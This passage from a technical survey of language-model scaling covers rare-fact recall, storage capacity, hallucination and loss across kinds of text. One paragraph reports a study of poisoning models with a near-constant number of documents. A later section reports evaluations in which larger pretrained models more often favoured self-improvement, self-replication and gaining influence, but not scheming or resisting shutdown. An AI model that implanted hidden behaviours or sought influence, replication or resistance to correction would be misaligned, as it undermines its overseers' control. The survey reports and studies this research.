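Rarity and difficulty are hard to tell apart in text, but they can be separated in board games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Its network estimates the game's result from each position, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves. They measured loss as the squared difference between the estimate and the actual result.

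In Connect Four, every game starts from the same empty board and then branches, so early positions come up far more often than late ones. The frequency of positions follows a power law, roughly as in language, even when the moves are random. But the frequent positions are the hardest to evaluate, because so much of the game is still to come. A conventional solver takes exponentially longer on them than on rare ones.

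The networks nevertheless had the lowest loss on the most frequent positions, and their loss rose smoothly as positions became rarer. Frequency affected the loss more than difficulty did. The loss did not show the sharp step between learned and unlearned units assumed in the quantization model, probably because positions are not independent units.

Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the trained program chose its moves. When play was less random, the frequencies of positions in the tail fell off more steeply, and the exponent relating playing strength to network size also changed. They did not find the straight-line relation between this exponent and the steepness of the tail that the quantization model predicts, but their result suggests that how often positions occur affects how strength scales.

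Oware is a test case for what happens when frequent positions matter little to winning. Players capture pieces until few are left, so many different games end with nearly the same board, and some endings are very common. The hundred or so most frequent positions were all openings, but beyond them more than 80 per cent were endings. A search can usually solve endings without much help from the network, whereas a mistake in the opening can lose the game.

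As the networks grew, they evaluated the endings of games better and the openings worse. Beyond a certain size, they also played worse. Networks trained with other settings became stronger, so these networks had not reached perfect play.

Learning by frequency explains only part of this. Larger networks have room for more positions, and the common endings are the next most frequent. But larger networks should also keep the openings, which include the most frequent positions of all. The largest network did learn the openings at first, then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros suspect this is because the expected result of an opening changes as the program's play changes, while the result of an ending is nearly fixed. The training targets do not change in this way for a language model that learns from a fixed collection of text.

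This explanation is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from training did not solve the problem, and the analysis leaves out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of those in training. The experiment does clearly show that average loss can be a poor measure of playing strength, because the largest Oware network's average loss continued to fall while the network got worse at openings.

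## How often a model must see a rare fact

A rare word can be easy to predict from context. "Ulaanbaatar" is uncommon in English, but a model can copy it from earlier in an article that has already used it five times. A rare fact, however, can consist entirely of common words. Every token in "Her birthday is 7 March" is frequent, but nothing else in the text implies the date. A model that has not stored it can only spread its probability evenly over the days of the year, for a loss of about 5.9 nats.

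In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) calls rare facts such as a university's founding year incompressible. Even if a model can narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, so storing the right one takes about 9 bits. Better grammar or reasoning does not reduce the number of bits. The model needs training text that states the fact often enough, and spare parameters to hold it.

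### Counting the documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how recall depends on the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They asked models to answer without looking anything up. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55 per cent when there were 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

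These counts overstate how often the text gives the answer. When the researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore contain the fact only three or four times.

People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had seldom answered them correctly either.

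For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10^18 parameters, though the paper's introduction puts the figure at 10^15. Neither figure is very useful as a forecast, because reaching 10^18 means extrapolating nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model, and the people in the comparison had text containing the answer. The result does show that each doubling in size helped only a little with rare facts.

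### Recall in newer models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference against publication databases, and the researchers combined its accuracy and relevance into a score between 0 and 1. They fitted this formula to 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

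score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. With these constants, multiplying the parameters by ten raises the score as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600. This comparison understates the value of repetition, because a topic with more works also has more references to learn. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores, and the scores of models of the same size differ by up to 0.23.

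Larger models could recall more obscure work. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 806 for the version with 405 billion. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters (their rounded constants give about 33 trillion). Both figures are far below Kandpal's, partly because Smith's curve steepens before it levels off. Smith's task is also easier, since a model can choose which ten references to give.

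Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. Without him, his co-authors compared its results with 301 human ratings. In that comparison, it never marked an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm some real ones.

Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models whose sizes are public. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not clearly recall more than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Better training methods seem to increase the skill a model has per parameter, but not the number of facts. Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes the relation with size somewhat tidier than it would otherwise be.

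### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly measured how much models store by training them on biographies of imaginary people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so the number of bits in these facts is known. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and the five facts together take about 47.

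Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures to each, or half as many after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

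A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but how much it can store depends on all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only about 1.3 times as much as mixture-of-experts models of the same total size that used 8.8 per cent of their parameters at a time. Li similarly found that total size predicted factual recall better than the number of parameters used per token.

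Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random token sequences, which have no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits the trained models saved in encoding them. On ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less of each passage as they learned more general patterns.

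*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. This figure evidently depends on what the model stores and how researchers test it. But in each set-up, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Although 7 billion parameters could hold all of Wikipedia, models two hundred times larger still miss many facts, partly because these experiments trained models on little besides the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of worthless text for every useful one, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as it did without the worthless text, and a third as much at 300. When they put a special token at the start of the useful text, much as a web address might mark it, the model stored half as much at 100 exposures, so it could learn which text was worth storing.

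### Why a model may ignore a small source

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text in varying proportions. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the training text or less. Above 30 per cent, it began to learn them steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text, but about 80 per cent of the facts when the share was 40 per cent. Recall made a similar jump when the mixture was fixed and model size increased.

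Training for longer hardly helped. At a share of 20 per cent, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. It had enough capacity to store them. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 140 million bits, while the biographies need about 15 million if their details vary as much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an ideal learner that divides a limited capacity to minimise its average loss. If a fact needs 9 bits and appears once in every 10 billion tokens, storing it saves 9 bits of loss each time it appears. This lowers the average loss by 9 × 10^−10 bits per token, or 10^−10 for each bit of capacity. The fact's size cancels out, so the value of storing a fact, per bit of capacity, equals its frequency.

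The same capacity could improve predictions of ordinary web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α, one more bit of capacity lowers it by αA/M^(α+1). The ideal learner stores the fact only if its frequency is higher than this reduction, so the lowest frequency worth storing falls as M^−(α+1).

Suppose that one more bit spent on web text lowers the average loss by 2 × 10^−10, and that spending it on the fact lowers the loss by only half as much. The learner should then ignore the fact however long training lasts, because further training does not change the fact's share of the text. With α = 0.283, which Gu and colleagues measured, a model with ten times the capacity gains about 19 times less from the next bit of web text, or roughly 10^−11, so storing the fact becomes the better use of space. If a source contains many equally frequent facts, they all become worth learning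 at about the same model size, which produces the jump. Facts in ordinary text vary in frequency, so they become worth learning one by one as model size grows.

To test the exponent, the researchers gave 10,000 biographies unequal frequencies and found the rarest ones that models of each size could recall. The threshold frequency fell as M^−1.15, compared with the predicted M^−1.28. In three families of open models, the threshold for questions about people and things of varying popularity also roughly followed a power law, though the slope differed between families. In the quantization model, the frequency of the rarest unit a network learns likewise falls as N^−(a+1).

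Discarding facts can therefore increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues found a training mixture from which the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only half of the biographies but held their total share of the mixture constant, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and the model's recall over the full set rose to 37 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent, each biography was still too rare, and recall was almost zero.

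The ideal learner is a simplification, since real training can fail to find the best division. The shares in these experiments are also much larger than those of most specialist sources. Wikipedia, for example, makes up less than 0.1 per cent of OLMo 2's training text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that implanting a rare behaviour took a nearly constant number of documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew about 43-fold over this range, so the same number of documents made up a far smaller share of the largest model's text. At first sight, this contradicts the idea that a fact's share of the text decides whether a model learns it.

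But the threshold share also falls as models grow. Between these two sizes, it falls by a factor of about 35 or 52, depending on which of Gu's two exponents is used. This nearly cancels the growth in text, so the required number of documents stays about the same. The comparison is speculative, because an implanted behaviour may not follow a rule measured on biographies.

### Facts that appear only once

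Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that good prediction itself leads a model to state falsehoods about rare facts. The first part of their argument concerns base models, which have had only pretraining, and extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to cases where a model is asked a question and may answer "I don't know".

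The argument assumes that the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, so knowing one person's doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that the training text contains no false statements for the model to copy, and that each person comes up as often in the questions as in the training text.

The probability that a new question concerns someone who never appears in the training text is roughly the share of birthday statements whose subject appears there exactly once. This share is called the singleton rate, and the estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If one statement is removed at random, the singleton rate is the probability that its subject appears nowhere else, in which case the remaining text gives no information about the date.

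The last premise is that the model is calibrated in a limited sense. The answers to which it assigns a reasonably high probability have about the same total probability in the model as in the training text. Pretraining encourages this, because a model that gave such answers too much or too little total probability could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities. If the text nearly always gives a date and rarely "I don't know", a calibrated model does the same, even for someone it has never read about, and that date is then almost certainly wrong.

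With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate is then no lower than

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, w is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of statements in the training text, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration.

If the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, s is 20 per cent. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model must therefore answer at least 18 per cent of questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1 per cent in this case, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. With only a million statements and the same s, the lower bound would drop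 below 8 per cent.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger network trained on the same text has the same bound. More text helps if it repeats rare facts faster than it introduces new ones. If the frequencies follow the power law in the quantization model, the singleton rate falls as the data grows, with the same exponent as the excess loss, a/(a+1). Ten times the text would then reduce a singleton rate of 20 per cent to about 11 per cent with a = 0.34, or about 17 per cent with a = 0.083.

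*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the original bound needs assumptions about the training distribution in addition to calibration. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that bound gives no information when the training text is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it. The newer formula gives no information for yes-or-no questions, where w is 1 and the second term is larger than any possible error rate. Many real facts also follow partial patterns, which let a model guess better than chance.

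Kalai and colleagues don't claim that every language model must make false statements. A program could answer from a fixed database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be uncalibrated and predict ordinary text badly.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues also argue that these statements persist because most tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who train or select models for high scores therefore favour guessing. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

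Suppose a model can correctly give 80 of 100 birthdays and has no information about the other 20. If it guesses those 20, it will average about 80.05 correct answers and 19.95 false ones. If it abstains, it will give 80 correct answers and no false ones. Under the usual grading, guessing therefore gains about 0.05 points. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing on 20 questions would gain an average of five points. The usual grading rewards guessing in both cases, but much less for birthdays.

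Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as abstaining. The model that guesses all 20 unknown birthdays now scores about −99, compared with 80 for the one that abstains. They want established tests to adopt this rule, because a few specialist tests of false statements would have little influence compared with all the tests that reward guessing.

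### Abstaining and looking things up

Abstention works only if a model can distinguish facts it has stored from those it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity partly predicts whether their answers are right. But a model that abstains readily can decline questions it could have answered correctly. Li found that refusals can lower measured recall by tens of percentage points in models with heavy safety training.

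A model that can look a fact up doesn't need to have stored it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts and became higher for them than for common ones. A simple search program that supplied three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, though it was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for them. Search doesn't fix the grading problem, because a model still gains by guessing when the search fails.

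Larger models could give both more correct answers and more false ones by abstaining less. The best evidence on this comes from Smith's references. The table shows the share of these references that the checking service fully verified, the share it could not verify at all, and the rest, which were mostly partial matches or uncertain cases.

| Llama model | Fully verified | Unverified | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
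| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% | 15% |

Invented references became less common as correct ones became more common. They also fell from 60 to 46 per cent of the references that were not fully verified, so larger models' failures were more often near misses. But the prompt asked for ten references and forbade any commentary, which gave the models no way to abstain, so a rise in correct references had to reduce the rest. Li's main score does not separate refusals from false answers either, because it counts only correct answers. Size does not guarantee that a model will abstain when it does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

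## Whether performance on other kinds of text keeps pace

Most of the studies so far tested models on text much like their training data. In use, a model trained mainly on American web pages might also have to continue a Nigerian newspaper article or a computer program. A difference like this between training data and test data is called a distribution shift. When scaling lowers a model's loss on text like its training data, its loss on other text might fall just as fast, more slowly or hardly at all.

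To compare performance on different kinds of text, researchers plot each model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. They often include checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The points usually lie close to a smooth line, called the loss-to-loss curve. If small and large models lie on the same curve, scaling moves a model along the curve without changing it.

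### Early signs of a fixed relation

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but also tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. The loss on all of these fell smoothly as models grew, almost in parallel with the loss on WebText2. The paper describes the gap between the losses as roughly constant in one passage and as growing very slowly in another. A large model part-way through training did about as well on other text as a smaller, fully trained model with the same loss on WebText2, so how a model reached its loss did not seem to matter.

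The gap in loss between two kinds of text can stay constant in absolute terms while growing in relative terms. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats on web pages and from 3.3 to 2.8 on books, the gap stays at 0.3 nats, but the loss on books goes from 10 per cent higher than on web pages to 12 per cent higher.

Researchers found a similar regularity in image classification. Taori and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier's accuracy on familiar images strongly predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, according to *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). Most changes to training did not alter this relation, but more varied training data did.

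In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this work to more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. In one comparison, they trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on a newer set built in much the same way. The two accuracies lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.997). Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the same line.

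The line is straight only on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. If models always score half a unit lower on the new images, one that gets 84 per cent on the familiar images gets 69 per cent on the new ones, and one that gets 97.7 per cent gets 93.3 per cent. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 4, but the ratio of the error rate on the new images to the error rate on the familiar ones rises from 1.9 to 2.9.

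Some shifts can weaken or even reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a task of finding tumours in images of tissue, the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can make the correlation negative, so that models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on new data.

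### The shape of the curve

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, fitted the curves for language models with a shifted power law:

L_other = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_other

L_train is a model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on, and E_train is the lower limit of that loss in its scaling law. L_other is the same model's loss on the other text. K and κ are fitted constants. E_other is the loss a model would have on the other text if it perfectly predicted the kind of text it was trained on. E_other can be much higher than the entropy of the other text, because a perfect predictor of English web pages might still predict code poorly.

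If the excess loss on the training text falls with compute as C^−a, then under the formula the excess loss on the other text falls as C^−κa. When κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and each nat of reduction in loss on the training text reduces loss on the other text by K nats. When κ is above 1, equal further reductions on the training text bring smaller and smaller reductions on the other text, and when κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones.

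Suppose K = 1 and the excess loss on the training text falls from 1 nat to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With κ = 1.5, each nat of reduction on the training text comes with a reduction of 1.29 nats on the other text in the first step, but only 0.91 in the second. With κ = 0.7, the ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.95.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six collections of web text, mathematics and code. Most of the curves from one collection to another were close to straight. The clearest exceptions ran from collections with little or no code to one that was all code, where κ was above 1. As a model of English improves, it also gets better at predicting code, but by less and less. Even between two broad collections such as SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, a model trained on one would level off at a higher loss on the other than a model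 trained directly on that other collection. Scaling cannot close this part of the gap, because it is part of E_other.

The researchers measured the loss on the right answer in multiple-choice tests and found that κ was mostly below 1. They suggest that the material for these tests lies in the tail of the training text, which models fit only when they are larger or later in training. They did not test this explanation, though it would agree with the order of learning in the quantization model.

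The same formula also relates models of equal size trained on equal amounts of different text, each tested on the kind of text it was trained on. Here κ, the ratio of the two scaling exponents, was always between 0.88 and 1.13, even when one model was trained on code and the other on web text. K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. Among realistic training collections, the choice of text seems to change the multiplier of the scaling law more than its exponent. Barkeshli's group found much larger differences in the exponent, but used artificial text far simpler than any real collection.

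Curves fitted to the smaller models also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times the compute. The predictions were less reliable for individual tests. In one trial, the researchers predicted the loss of a large model trained on a new dataset, using eight small runs on that dataset and existing runs on an old one. Their two methods were wrong by 1.2 and 1.6 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, but by 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers suspect that poor estimates of the floors cause many of the failures.

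### What moves the curve

Brandfonbrener's models all had the same architecture and very similar training settings, so it was unclear from them whether other choices would change the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with over 6,000 checkpoints, changing one feature of training at a time and checking whether the new models lay on the old curve.

Changing the training text shifted the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from the same collection shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also had a small effect. Model size, context length, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) had almost no effect.

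Architecture also made little difference, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent network. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is educational web text, C4 is general web text, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted material.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on the same kind of text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tests |
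|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two architectures reach the same loss on the kind of text they were trained on and similar losses on other kinds. The models trained on the Pile predict text better on average than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, but do much worse on the tests. More than half of the gap in test scores comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic subjects, for which educational text is good preparation. A developer who chose the training data by average loss on general text would have picked the Pile.

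Architecture still has some effect. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba and Llama both had a loss of 2.90 on their training source, but on ARC-Easy Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. A smaller pair trained on the same text showed a similar gap. With the other training collections, the gap was smaller, and Llama sometimes had the lower loss.

The experiments also covered only conventional training. Some public models did not fall on the curve, perhaps because they use the same embedding table for input and output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a study in which gradually adding layers during training changed how well lower loss carried over to test accuracy. They think it unlikely that larger models would behave differently, but most of their evidence comes from small ones.

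### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Lourie and colleagues generalise from these results. They argue that if the training data is fixed, a model's capabilities depend only on its pretraining loss, however the model reached it. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). If they are right, researchers could compare network designs by loss without knowing in advance which abilities will appear at a given loss. The claim does not extend to changes in the data, as the comparison of FineWeb-Edu and the Pile shows.

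Lourie and colleagues checked the claim on two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the network's internal activity. On several tests that even small models can partly solve, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both versions. The models had at most 134 million parameters, and the researchers treat this correspondence between loss and accuracy as an assumption to check in each new study.

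Mayilvahanan's evidence mostly concerns loss on the right answer, which is narrower than ability, and accuracy on a task need not follow that loss smoothly. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though its loss on the right answers followed a smooth curve throughout.

In an earlier study, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found models that had equal loss but unequal abilities. They generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they knew, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models nearly to that level. Most of the models learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to recover a hidden property of the sentence, such as the grammatical category of one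 of its parts.

The experiment compared three ways of reaching almost the same loss. Two were models with 235 million parameters, one trained normally and the other with an extra objective designed to make its internal activity less useful. The third was a table of the exact probabilities, which were used in place of internal activity.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
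| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of probabilities has the best possible loss and the worst accuracy. Even without sabotage, accuracy varied among models with nearly the same loss. It kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 per cent on three kinds of artificial text.

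Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Text remains partly unpredictable even for a perfect model, so each batch keeps moving the parameters after the loss has reached its minimum. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this movement leads a network towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the tasks.

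For example, a network trained on text made of matching brackets could fill in a missing bracket by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by memorising sentences with a large set of random features. Both methods can predict the missing bracket perfectly, but only the first helps with the new task of finding the difference between the two numbers. The first is also the flatter solution. A larger network can represent every solution a smaller one can, as well as others that may be flatter still.

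This contradicts the broadest reading of Lourie's claim, but not most of Mayilvahanan's results. Two models that give every word the same probability in every context would write the same text and choose the same answers. Liu and colleagues found differences in what another program could learn from the models' internal activity. Those differences matter when developers train a model further, but Mayilvahanan's group tested models without further training. Liu's effect was also strongest in models at their minimum loss, and real language models are further from theirs.

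Liu and colleagues cite a finding from Xie and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the claim. In that study, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt, without further training, than smaller models with similar perplexity. The correspondence therefore looks like a useful regularity of conventional training rather than something the loss guarantees.

### Measuring whether a gap narrows

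The gap between losses on two kinds of text may change along a fixed loss-to-loss curve. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured such gaps in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 transformers, 85 on each of three text collections, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The collections were CommonPile (openly licensed and public-domain text), DCLM Baseline (filtered web text) and Nemotron-CC (web text partly reworded by other models). For each budget, they found the best split between model size and data.

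They assume that the loss on each kind of test text falls as a simple power of compute, F, with no floor. The ratio of two losses is then also a power law:

L_other / L_base = γ × F^Δβ, where Δβ = β_base − β_other

L_base is the loss on the baseline text, β is the exponent for each kind of text, and γ sets the initial gap. If the loss on the other text falls faster, β_other is the larger exponent, Δβ is negative and the ratio shrinks. If the other text starts with the higher loss, the gap therefore narrows when Δβ is negative and widens when it is positive.

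In the models trained on Nemotron-CC, for instance, the loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the whole range of compute, and the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The exponents are about 0.098 and 0.146, so Δβ is −0.048. The ratio of the humanities loss to the science and mathematics loss falls by about 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, and from 1.29 to 1.03 over the whole range.

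Gaps between subjects also narrowed with the other two collections. With CommonPile, the models initially did 29 per cent worse on the humanities than on science and mathematics, 16 per cent worse on the social sciences and 19 per cent worse on other subjects. By 10^20 operations, all three gaps were under 5 per cent. With DCLM, the humanities gap shrank from 21 to 12 per cent.

The prompt lists the possible answers, and the score depends on the probability the model gives to the full text of the right one. Some of the improvement may come from learning to repeat a listed answer, which would help in every subject. The results therefore need not mean that the models were learning philosophy faster than physics.

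### Varieties of English

Held and colleagues' second comparison used the International Corpus of English, which collects writing from different countries in a consistent way. Loss fell for every variety as compute increased. But with each tenfold increase, loss relative to US English improved by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for Canadian English and worsened by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent for Nigerian English and 0.5 to 0.9 per cent for Sri Lankan English. The gap between Singapore English and US English hardly changed.

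Across the ten varieties, the slopes correlated with how many English speakers each country had online when researchers collected the corpus, at 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the training collection. Countries with ten times as many speakers tended to have slopes better by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. With only ten varieties, though, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.96. Using three training collections adds little certainty, because the countries are the same each time.

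A constant difference in loss, like the one Kaplan's group described, could account for some of the widening. If the loss fell from 1.2 to 1.0 on US English and from 1.3 to 1.1 on another variety over the hundredfold range of compute, the ratio of the second loss to the first would rise by about 0.8 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, as much as the largest effect reported for Nigeria.

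A constant difference probably does not explain all of the widening. If it did, the varieties with the largest gaps would have the steepest slopes, and gap size would be related to the number of speakers in the same way as slope. Held and colleagues found no clear relation between initial losses and the number of speakers. With CommonPile, Nigeria and Singapore also started within a percentage point of each other, but only Nigeria fell further behind.

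Increasing model size and data had different effects. When the researchers fixed the training text at 10 billion tokens and used larger models, the gaps changed much as they had before. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, performance on all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost the same. This fits the ideal learner that Gu and colleagues described, which doesn't learn patterns below a certain frequency until it has more capacity, however long training lasts. Patterns specific to Nigerian English are rare in these collections, so a small model may never have the capacity to learn them.

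It fits less well with a single loss-to-loss curve for each training collection. If larger models and longer training both move models along the same curve, they should change the gaps in the same way wherever they reach the same losses. The two experiments may have covered different parts of the curve, or model size may shift the curve by less than one per cent, which would be hard to see in Mayilvahanan's plots.

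### Answers about risky behaviour

The third comparison used 154 sets of questions that Anthropic generated with language models to test for worrying tendencies in AI systems. Held and colleagues grouped them into five categories and measured the average probability their models assigned to the risky answers.

As compute increased, the models became more likely to choose answers that favoured self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. Overall, they did not become more likely to choose answers that favoured scheming (such as deceiving a user) or resisting correction (such as refusing to be shut down). The table shows the change in the probability of each kind of answer, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in compute.

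| Training text | Scheming | Resisting correction |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that pretraining at larger scale increases risks related to capability and influence but not adversarial ones. This division depends partly on how they sorted the questions, since they counted a desire to acquire power as influence but a desire to acquire it discreetly as scheming. The models had also only been pretrained, so their answers reflect which replies seem likely to follow such questions in text. A model can give a high probability to the sentence "I want more computing power" without doing anything to get it.

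### Extending the slopes

The largest budget in these experiments was 10^20 operations. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23, roughly 6,000 times as much. The slopes come from a hundredfold range of compute, so applying them to Chinchilla means extrapolating across a further 6,000-fold increase.

The extrapolation gives a plausible answer for varieties of English, at least. At the largest compute budget, the models trained on CommonPile did about 5 per cent worse on Nigerian English than on US English. If the ratio between the two kept growing by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, the gap would be roughly 6 to 8 per cent at Chinchilla's scale.

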